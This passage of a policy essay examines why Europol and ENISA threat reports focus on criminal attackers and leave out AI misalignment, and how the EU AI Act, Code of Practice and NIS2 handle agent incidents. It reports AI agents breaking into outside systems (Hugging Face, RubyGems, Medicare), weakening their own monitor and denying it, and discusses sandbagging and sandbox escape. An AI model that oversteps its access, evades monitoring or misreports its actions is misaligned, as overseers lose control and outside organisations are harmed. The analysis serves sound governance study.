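Criminologists have long questioned the evidence behind these assessments. In *The incantations of the EU organised crime policy making* (2009), Petrus van Duyne and Tom Vander Beken criticised the EU's vague concept of organised crime and the weak methods of the reports based on it. Europol has since changed its procedures. It replaced its old series of organised crime reports with the present one in 2013, and in 2025 it published comments by its academic advisers, including their request for clear and consistent definitions.

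Printing criticism is a good sign but only a partial answer, since the same volume still left "fully autonomous AI" undefined. Europol's 2026 assessment names its five groups of indicators but doesn't explain how analysts score them or weigh them against each other. Readers therefore can't tell what change in the evidence would lead Europol to rank AI agents higher or lower.

The data explanation fits most of what Europol writes about AI. Its best-documented case, the subscription service for AI-generated child abuse images, came from a police investigation. But the explanation does not fit the most speculative passages. Europol predicted AI-controlled criminal networks in 2025, and in 2026 it described autonomous cybercrime without citing a case. When its analysts went beyond their data, they still imagined criminals. They could have used open sources to imagine other threats, since OpenAI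 had described tests for unwanted behaviour in a document that Europol cited in 2023.

ENISA fits the data explanation less well, because its definition of an incident does not require an attacker. Its data do lean somewhat towards attacks, since companies rarely publicise their accidents. But ENISA also receives official information, and under the Cybersecurity Act it reports every year on incidents that member states and telecom companies have notified. These can include failures that no attacker caused.

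### Threats and requests

Catherine De Bolle, Europol's director, calls the 2026 assessment "a critical call to action". Europol wants online services to keep similar kinds of data for similar periods, because investigators often ask for records that no longer exist. It wants lawful access to data, new rules on the criminal use of encrypted services, and closer cooperation with the companies that hold the information. It also wants police forces to invest in AI to close a "velocity gap" with faster criminals. It made a related request in 2019, for interception by design in 5G networks.

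These requests are easy to find in the assessment, but it is much harder to show that they influenced which threats Europol chose to write about. Police do lose evidence when a hosting company deletes its records, and an agency that wanted to solve more crimes would make the same requests as one that wanted to grow.

Securitisation theory makes it possible to study such documents without deciding whether their authors are sincere. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, an issue becomes a matter of security when somebody with enough authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state or a national identity, and the audience accepts this. Governments can then justify emergency measures that normal politics would not allow.

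The claim alone is only a "securitising move", because the audience can reject it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde study what the claim does, so a securitised danger may still be real. A researcher who applies their theory to Europol would look for the thing under threat, the audience and the exceptional measure.

The 2026 assessment has some of these elements. De Bolle speaks with authority, describes threats to society, and asks others to act. But Europol does not say that fraud or ransomware threatens the survival of the EU. Longer data retention also requires ordinary legislation, which members of parliament can amend or reject. Didier Bigo and other scholars put more weight on the daily routines of security professionals, such as the databases they keep and the categories they use. Their approach suits a report with a methodological appendix better than a theory about dramatic speech does.

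Neither approach alone explains why agencies look for a malicious actor. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde discuss environmental threats at length, and a drought can happen without anyone intending it. Virkkunen reportedly called loss of human control the most serious security threat from AI, which is a securitising move. MI5's director general warned about autonomous AI in 2025 and announced a new AI centre inside MI5 a year later. An agency that only wanted to grow could therefore have found warnings about misalignment useful.

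A narrower version of the interest explanation is more convincing: agencies emphasise the dangers they can help remedy. If a phone company keeps its records for longer, Europol can help find a fraudster, but the records would not help anyone retrain a misaligned model. On this view, Europol writes more about the problems it knows how to solve, as most organisations do, and need not be exaggerating crime or hiding misalignment.

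### Two proposals to enlarge the agencies

In June 2026 the Commission proposed a new law for Europol, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), arguing that criminals now use AI and large amounts of data in ways that no member state can match efficiently alone. The extra cost to the EU would be about 1.053 billion euros over the implementation period, and member states would spend about 590 million in the first seven years. The Commission calls its figures for 2028 and later indicative because the EU has not yet agreed on its next long-term budget.

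*EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the plan would double Europol's staff and widen its powers over data, and that rights groups warn of growing surveillance. The title slightly overstates the plan, since the Commission says coercive powers would stay with the member states. But Europol would get offices inside the national units that work with it, to bring its analysts and tools into daily investigations.

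Europol could also process personal data about people outside its present categories when necessary and proportionate for its work. The Commission says police now receive so much unsorted data that they often cannot tell at first who is a suspect. Europol would have to keep the data separate, inform its data protection officer and delete the data once it had served its purpose. In *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026), the civil liberties group Statewatch objects to Europol's wider access to data and to plans for more AI in policing.

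More data would not necessarily reveal misaligned agents, because Europol would still be collecting it to fight crime. The Commission's treatment of hybrid threats, such as cyberattacks and attacks on infrastructure by hostile states, suggests that this limit is firm. Some of those consulted considered a wider mandate on hybrid threats politically sensitive. Under the proposal, Europol could deal with a hybrid threat if it involved a crime Europol already covered. The same condition would presumably apply to break-ins by AI agents.

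The Commission had proposed a new law for ENISA in January 2026, with the same title, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). ENISA's new tasks would cost up to 161.3 million euros over five years. The Commission bases this proposal on the EU treaty's internal market provisions, and the Europol proposal on the articles about police cooperation. If both become law, the difference between the two agencies' mandates will probably remain.

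The Commission's case for a bigger ENISA contains the clearest link between a threat report and a request for resources. The Commission begins by saying that the threat landscape has changed significantly since 2019 and that cyberattacks have surged, with ransomware at their core. Its footnotes for these claims cite ENISA's own threat reports for 2024 and 2025.

This is less damning than it sounds, because ENISA is the EU's centre of expertise on the subject and the Commission would look odd ignoring its reports. The Commission also had a separate evaluation, which found that ENISA had struggled to meet growing demands and fill specialist posts, partly because IT specialists are scarce everywhere. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, also wants new tasks to come with adequate resources and specialist staff, according to Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity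 Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains*.

The footnotes prove that officials used a threat report to support a bigger budget, but not that ENISA wrote the report for that purpose or left anything out to strengthen the argument. When the Commission names "misalignment" as one of the problems the new law should solve, it means the gap between EU cybersecurity policy and what governments and companies need.

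The European Parliament has not yet decided on the ENISA proposal. In *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*, Tar and Newman (2026) reported a provisional timetable under which the industry committee would vote in January 2027 and the whole Parliament in March.

### What security companies can see

Security companies have helped write some of the agencies' reports and supplied evidence for others. Trend Micro co-wrote and published the 2020 report on criminal uses of AI. In 2023 Europol relied on a demonstration by Check Point when it wrote about malware made with ChatGPT, and in 2025 ENISA repeated KnowBe4's figure for phishing emails that used AI.

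In its 2026 assessment, Europol cites such companies in about seven of the 45 notes and its own reports, announcements and web pages in 21. Industry sources are a fairly small part of the whole, but they matter more for AI. The only note in the part headed "Automation and AI" cites the Unit 42 article on malicious language models, and the claim about jailbroken public models also comes from industry.

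These companies have a commercial reason to emphasise attackers, because customers buy products such as email filters to protect themselves from attacks, rarely from accidents. They also emphasise attackers because attacks are most of what their staff see when studying malware, criminal forums and break-ins on customers' networks. A Unit 42 researcher can find a language model on sale to criminals, but would normally have no access to OpenAI's test runs.

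An AI developer can see much more of its own agents' behaviour. OpenAI, for example, found the Medicare break-in when it reviewed its records. If agencies drew on developers as often as they draw on security companies, they might therefore hear more about misalignment, but they would also depend on what the developers chose to disclose, and when.

Security firms do not seem to be the main reason agencies look for a malicious actor. Europol's 2023 report on ChatGPT came from workshops with its own specialists, and it focused on criminals as much as the 2020 report written with Trend Micro did. If anything, the 2020 report came closer to misalignment, because it described how the CycleGAN network had cheated. Europol's 2025 assessment also concentrates on criminals in its main passage on AI, and that passage has no notes citing security firms or any other source.

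The firms more plausibly affect the details. Europol and ENISA would probably have warned about AI-written phishing without KnowBe4, but they might not have included the 80 per cent figure. Europol also depends on private firms in its operations. It writes that they map criminal infrastructure and give technical support when police take it down. Its analysts therefore already know people at these firms and would naturally ask them about AI as well.

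### Too speculative, or somebody else's job

The agencies may have considered misalignment and left it out for good reasons. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A police agency that read those results could reasonably decide to focus on fraud instead.

BSI hardly mentioned misalignment in January 2025, while the Five Eyes agencies warned about deceptive agents in May 2026. This timing somewhat supports the explanation that officials were following the evidence.

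Speculativeness is a weaker explanation for the omission of misalignment from Europol's forecasts. In 2025 these included brain-computer interfaces and criminal networks run entirely by AI, so Europol's analysts cannot have had a general rule against speculative topics. They might have judged misalignment less likely than AI-controlled crime, but they did not say so, and it is hard to see how they could have compared the two without describing both.

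The other version of this explanation is that misalignment is another body's responsibility. In the EU, that would mainly be the European AI Office, which supervises the developers of the most capable models. ENISA's July 2026 paper refers to the AI Act and its Code of Practice, so ENISA had at least considered who was responsible for these models. The Cybersecurity Act, in the version on EUR-Lex, requires ENISA to avoid duplicating the work of member states, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, so that rule doesn't cover it.

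ENISA explicitly left the ethics of AI to other bodies in 2020, but it has not done the same for misalignment. Lepassaar came closest in his interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, but he disputed how others described the danger and did not call it speculative or assign it to the AI Office. The interview also came after the reports it might help to explain.

### Causes on record and motives to guess at

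Some of the causes are on record. Europol's job is to deal with crime, and it bases its assessment of internet crime mainly on police investigations. The part on AI has only one source, a security company. The requests for data and money are also public. The motives behind the choice of threats are inferences, because no published memo shows an official dropping misalignment to protect a budget, or an analyst considering it and deciding to leave it to the AI Office.

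Europol's mandate and data together explain most of its focus on malicious actors, so there is little need to suspect anyone's motives. They explain less of ENISA's focus, because ENISA has a broad mandate and its data can include accidents. The type of document probably matters more for ENISA, since readers of an annual threat report expect to learn what attackers have been doing.

Interviews could fill some of the gaps. A researcher could ask the people who drafted Europol's sentence on AI-controlled networks what they meant, and whether anyone asked where the networks' criminal purpose would come from. The seven people credited with the 2020 report could say who suggested the CycleGAN example and why the report presents it as a technique for criminals. Former staff might speak more freely than current staff.

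Officials' answers would need checking, because "it was outside our mandate" is a respectable explanation to give years later, even if nobody discussed the mandate at the time. Officials may also struggle to remember what they thought about AI agents before the incidents of 2026 made them famous.

Drafting records would be better evidence because people wrote them before they knew what would happen. The most useful would be the writers' instructions, earlier drafts, and comments from member states, companies and outside reviewers. EU rules give the public a right to request documents from agencies such as Europol and ENISA, but the agencies can refuse in order to protect public security or their internal decision-making.

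A deleted paragraph about AI systems breaking into computers unprompted would be especially informative. If a manager had cut it as a matter for the AI Office, that would support the idea of delegation. A note asking for a real case would suggest that the topic was left out for lack of data, and a complaint that the paragraph weakened the argument for data retention would suggest institutional interest. If the drafts contain no such paragraph and no comment asking for one, the most likely explanation is that the drafters, who had spent their careers on criminals and hackers, never thought of it.

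## Whether the focus on attackers displaces attention to misalignment

If European threat reports omit misalignment because their drafters never thought of it, the omission matters less when another public body is working on the subject, which in the EU is mainly the European AI Office. It is harder to show that the focus on attackers draws attention away from misalignment, and nobody seems to have published staff or budget figures that show this directly. The focus does fairly little harm if other bodies cover misalignment and learn of incidents, and if defences against hackers also restrain misaligned agents.

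### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The European Commission published its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it get a recognised way to comply with the AI Act, while other companies have to show that they comply by another route. Independent experts drafted the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part relevant here, over nine months with comments from companies and civil society. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the drafters assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

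CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that these companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists misalignment with human intent or values first among the possible sources.

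An appendix lists model tendencies that could create such risks. They include misalignment, invented facts and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the duties the law would impose on a person in a similar position. Lawlessness is a better description than any category in the threat reports for an agent that hacks a server to finish its research.

Companies have a good deal of discretion under the rules, and each writes its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too. A company must do a full assessment at least before it puts a model on the market, but earlier in development, lighter tests at points it chooses can be enough. The break-ins of 2026 mostly involved models in training or testing, when the lighter rules apply.

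Still, EU policy on AI does cover misalignment. This supports the explanation that Europol and ENISA leave it out of their reports because other EU bodies are responsible for it, although neither agency has given that reason.

### The AI Office's first test

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. In late August the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies about their safety and security measures.

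Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. One case was the break-in at Hugging Face. In the other, Anthropic's model Claude got into the systems of three organisations during tests. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the first requests to AI companies covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

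Virkkunen thinks the EU already has the rules it needs. She told Reuters, in an interview carried by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), that the AI Act covers the whole life of a model. She rejected the complaint that the Act was out of date, saying that legislators had required risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. The Commission had taken the same position in September. It told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired.

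Some lawyers doubt this. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but a company that loses track of an agent in its laboratory could say it never meant to run such a test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

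The Commission may soon have to take a position. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

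Virkkunen is right that the rules name the risk, but a court may have to decide whether they apply to unreleased models. If it sides with the lawyers who doubt that they do, the EU will have delegated responsibility for misalignment to an office that cannot act on many of the best-documented cases.

Even a clear legal victory would leave practical problems. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company facing restrictions can say it has shut the model down and is using a different one. He wants regulators to specify what they can require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the powers are sufficient but that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and expertise.

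The office is small for its job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone.

They also wrote in July 2025 that AI Office staff constantly had to meet urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the office. They wanted a foresight unit. Europol and ENISA do this kind of forecasting for crime and cyberattacks. An agency can reasonably leave regulating misaligned models to the AI Office, but if the office has no time to look ahead and the agencies forecast only what attackers might do, no EU body is forecasting what misaligned models might do.

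### Two reports about one break-in

The AI Act and NIS2, the EU directive on the security of important services, both require companies to report incidents, but the duty falls on different companies and the reports go to different places.

| | NIS2 | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The organisation that suffered the incident | The developer of the model involved |
| Recipient | National cybersecurity response team or authority | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
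| Threshold | A significant incident | A serious incident |
| First report | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notification within 72 | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Final report | Within a month of the notification | Within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Cause | Early warning mentions any suspicion of malice | Final report analyses the model's behaviour |

The AI Act only requires developers to report "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These deadlines don't apply to companies that have not signed the Code.

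The reporting periods also start at different times. A hospital covered by NIS2 has to act once it becomes aware of a significant break-in, while a developer has to act once it learns that its model was involved, which can be much later. If the Medicare breach had happened in Europe and counted as serious, OpenAI would have had until about 17 August to report it, more than three weeks before it emailed the Australians.

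The hospital can therefore describe the intrusion but may well blame a criminal, while the developer can explain the agent's behaviour but may know little about the damage. Somebody has to realise that their reports describe the same event. ENISA is poorly placed to do this, because under NIS2 it receives only quarterly summaries of anonymised, aggregated data from member states. The AI Office has the developer's account, but confidentiality rules protect what companies send it, which could slow any exchange.

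ENISA has ties to the AI Office. Agence Europe writes that ENISA supports the Commission department to which the AI Office belongs, and that Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. This contact is useful, but it concerns how a model could help a hacker. It doesn't show that anyone at ENISA reads the AI Office's incident reports, or that ENISA would change its annual assessment if they did.

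The Code asks developers to search police reports, media coverage, research papers and incident databases for signs that their models have caused harm. If Europol and ENISA also searched developers' disclosures when preparing their assessments, they might find the causes of some unexplained intrusions.

### RubyGems, a wiki and a gym

On 12 May 2026 the security team of RubyGems, a site for sharing code in the programming language Ruby, announced "a major malicious attack". Somebody was uploading hundreds of suspicious packages. RubyGems stopped new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

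Four months later, three outside researchers traced the attack to OpenAI's agents. Willison (2026) summarises their evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many packages had "oai" in the name, the author field or the email address, and they fetched files with tricks similar to those used by the agents that took over the German wiki. Many of them abused a site that automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages, in order to collect public information from British government websites. One agent had labelled its own code a "malicious crawler". There were also attempts to steal login keys, but it is unclear whether they worked.

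OpenAI confirmed the episode and said the agents had used RubyGems only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. The researchers say OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison points out that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face break-in, or found it and kept quiet.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident") quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the AI Office received no formal report, though the office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. Soares says the AI Act required a report, but Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

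The uncertainty is understandable, because four days without new accounts on a site for programmers does not obviously fit the Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The Code's "serious cybersecurity breach" fits better, and OpenAI has signed the Code, but people can still disagree about what counts as "serious".

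Commentators disagree about other cases too. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the law may not have required OpenAI's report. Hennis works for a company that sells training on the AI Act, and so has some interest in the rules looking complicated, but the Commission has not made them easy to understand.

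NIS2 would probably not have helped with RubyGems, since an American non-profit runs the site. The takeover of the wiki for German software developers would very likely have fallen outside both NIS2 and the AI Act. NIS2 mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in particular sectors, and *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) places the episode below the AI Act's threshold.

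A European version of the Australian gym booking would also fall outside both, because the gym would be too small for NIS2 and a lost place in a class is not a serious incident. The developer might never learn that it had happened.

OpenAI's agents also weakened the system that monitored them, and one of them denied it, but they did not damage anyone else's systems. The Code calls a situation that could have become a serious incident a "near miss", but companies are asked for data on near misses only when these seem connected to a serious incident they are already reporting. Under NIS2, organisations can report near misses voluntarily. An AI company that found such behaviour in its own laboratory could therefore leave it unreported without clearly breaking either set of rules.

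No agency could investigate every one of these small events, but they are often the only warning of worse ones. The RubyGems attack came two months before the Hugging Face break-in. If the AI Office had known in May that OpenAI's agents were using other people's websites to get onto the internet, it could have asked how the company contained the agents, although it could not yet have compelled an answer.

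A focus on attackers did some harm in this case. RubyGems reasonably treated the uploads as malicious, and a normal security investigation would not have led its staff to suspect that they came from an AI company's research task. Only researchers who were already studying rogue agents made the connection.

### Carnegie Europe on the governance gap

Writing for the think tank Carnegie Europe in July 2026, Csernatoni and Pawlak made the broader argument that European rules fit human attackers better than autonomous systems. They say security frameworks built around "human adversaries, identifiable operators, and sequential attack chains" are already under strain. An AI agent can continuously look for weaknesses, write code to exploit them and try again, so defenders may not see the orderly steps they expect from a human intruder.

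Their opening example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026. Within days it had more than 1.5 million agent accounts belonging to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly ninety each. A badly configured database then exposed 1.5 million access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords, along with tens of thousands of email addresses and private messages between agents.

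A careless administrator could have caused the same leak on a site for humans. Csernatoni and Pawlak are interested in what happens afterwards. If somebody uses a stolen token to give an agent orders, it is hard to tell whether the agent's owner, the thief or the agent itself was behind its next action. This is a good reason to doubt threat reports whose format requires a named actor.

But their argument is mainly about autonomy. In their introduction, they also cite Chinese-linked groups that used Claude against foreign governments, which is misuse, and Anthropic's decision to restrict a model because it was so good at finding flaws. They write that agents can increasingly function as actors themselves, but the governance gap they describe would exist even if every agent were perfectly aligned.

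They also wrote before the AI Office received its enforcement powers and before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Their evidence supports the claim that existing frameworks are poorly suited to AI agents, but it does not show that officials neglected misalignment because they were focused on hackers.

Their recommendation that the EU depend less on American models also matters for delegation. When they wrote, a US export-control order had required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, which in practice disabled the models for every customer. European testers cannot check a model for misalignment if they cannot use it, so a US government decision could interrupt the work of even a well-staffed AI Office.

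### Which safeguards depend on the cause

An organisation that uses AI agents can sometimes prevent them from doing harm without knowing why they might do it. In September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to Soares, the model had found information online and guessed login details that it believed were within the scope of the test. That looks more like a mistake about the rules than disregard for them. But blocking the model's access to outside systems would have protected the three companies whether it was confused, misaligned or under a hacker's control.

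Other safeguards work only against particular causes, as the table shows.

| Safeguard | Hidden instructions from an attacker | Misread instructions or invented facts | Unwanted goal learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |
| Logs the agent cannot edit | Show what it did | Show what it did | Show what it did, but perhaps not why |
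| Shutdown | Works | Works | Works unless the agent can interfere |
| Filters for suspicious text | Catch some attacks | Little use | Little use |
| Accuracy tests | Little use | Find many errors | Little use if the agent is competent |
| Tests the agent cannot recognise as tests | Little use | Some use | Can reveal behaviour it otherwise hides |
| Changes to training | Some use | Some use | The main remedy |

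BSI, ANSSI and the Five Eyes agencies all recommend limiting what AI systems may do (first three rows of the table), which is the best argument against worrying about the agencies' focus on attackers.

The protection may be weaker than it looks, because people who worry about attackers tend to restrict outside inputs. Suppose a company installs an excellent filter for hidden instructions. Its security team might then decide that the mail assistant is safe and let it delete messages without approval. That would be sensible if outsiders were the only danger, but the approval requirement also guarded against harmful actions that no attacker prompted.

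Another limit is that somebody thinking about ordinary data theft might not consider some of the routes AI agents use. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through RubyGems, a site for sharing code. Hundreds of agents that keep looking for a way round a safeguard may find one, even if the safeguard would stop a hurried employee.

The cases in the last two rows need work that a cybersecurity agency can hardly do from outside. If a model has learned from training that results matter more than permission, somebody has to detect this and change the training. Detection is difficult when a model behaves better under observation. The European Commission therefore wants tests that minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. It also wants testers to have enough time, typically at least 20 business days, and, where appropriate, access to the model's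 reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards.

Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can run tests like these. ENISA's threat report could still have included a paragraph explaining that such tests exist and that good permissions do not replace them.

### The model as an insider

The Code's safety chapter also proposes counting AI models among possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, which would bring misalignment into ordinary security work. Developers have to protect themselves against sabotage by their own models and against models copying their own parameters (the numbers that make them work) out of secure storage. The suggested measures include background checks for staff, sandboxes for models, and inspections of training data for signs of tampering.

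Treating AI agents as insiders is a good idea, mostly because insider programmes already deal with people who have legitimate access. A bank requires a second signature from all cashiers, including those who merely make mistakes, without waiting for proof that any of them is dishonest. European agencies could likewise apply controls to all AI agents without waiting for proof that they are misaligned, since ENISA already counts careless insiders as threat actors.

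The comparison between AI agents and employees is weaker in some respects. The risk of losing their jobs or going to prison keeps many employees honest, but an agent has no career to protect. A company may also run thousands of copies of the same model, so a fault in one is probably present in all of them, whereas a bank's cashiers are unlikely to all become dishonest at the same time. But employees would not tolerate being tested a thousand times with the same opportunity to misbehave, and a company can do this to a model before giving it access to anything.

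The Code's own version is also narrower than it could be. Its definition refers to "hostile operations", and an agent trying to finish a report isn't hostile. The measures mainly protect the developer's secrets, above all the parameters of unreleased models, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face, RubyGems and Medicare were insiders at other organisations. A hospital or ministry that wanted to use the idea would have to apply it to its own agents and also allow for agents from other organisations.

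### Whether one worry displaces another

Researchers have mainly studied the opposite effect, in which talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms that AI is causing now, such as discrimination and misinformation. Critics of AI safety often say this happens. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Preregistering means committing to the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

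In one study, some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern, so that each new worry leaves less for the others. It also makes the reverse claim, that warnings about criminals reduce concern about misalignment, somewhat less plausible. But there are several reasons not to apply the result directly to Europol or ENISA.

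A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but an agency that assigns an analyst to ransomware for six months cannot also assign her to misaligned agents during that time. The experiments measured what people thought after reading some headlines, whereas an agency's priorities build up over years through its data, recruitment and contacts. Mandates also determine what officials work on, whatever they worry about.

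Immediate harms were already by far the main concern of participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and a well-established concern may be hard to displace. Misalignment is the weaker concern in most European security agencies, so it could be easier to displace, though the experiments were not designed to test that.

Events in 2026 suggest that attackers and misalignment can also gain attention together. The Commission's requests to AI companies treat both outside threats to models and models that break out as security issues. MI5's new AI centre grew out of a speech that covered both terrorists and autonomous systems. In these cases, after misaligned agents had attacked somebody, officials who already cared about attackers seem to have found it fairly natural to care about misaligned agents too.

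Attention to attackers may be more likely to displace attention to misalignment inside the AI Office than between the Office and the security agencies. Developers must always assess four risks. Three of them (weapons, cyber offence and manipulation) mostly concern what people might do with a model, and only loss of control centres on what the model itself might do. About forty people at the Office must cover all four, while also writing requests to more than thirty companies and preparing for a possible legal fight with two of them. A breakdown of how they spend their time, before and after the summer of 2026, would be better evidence of displacement than anything in a threat report.
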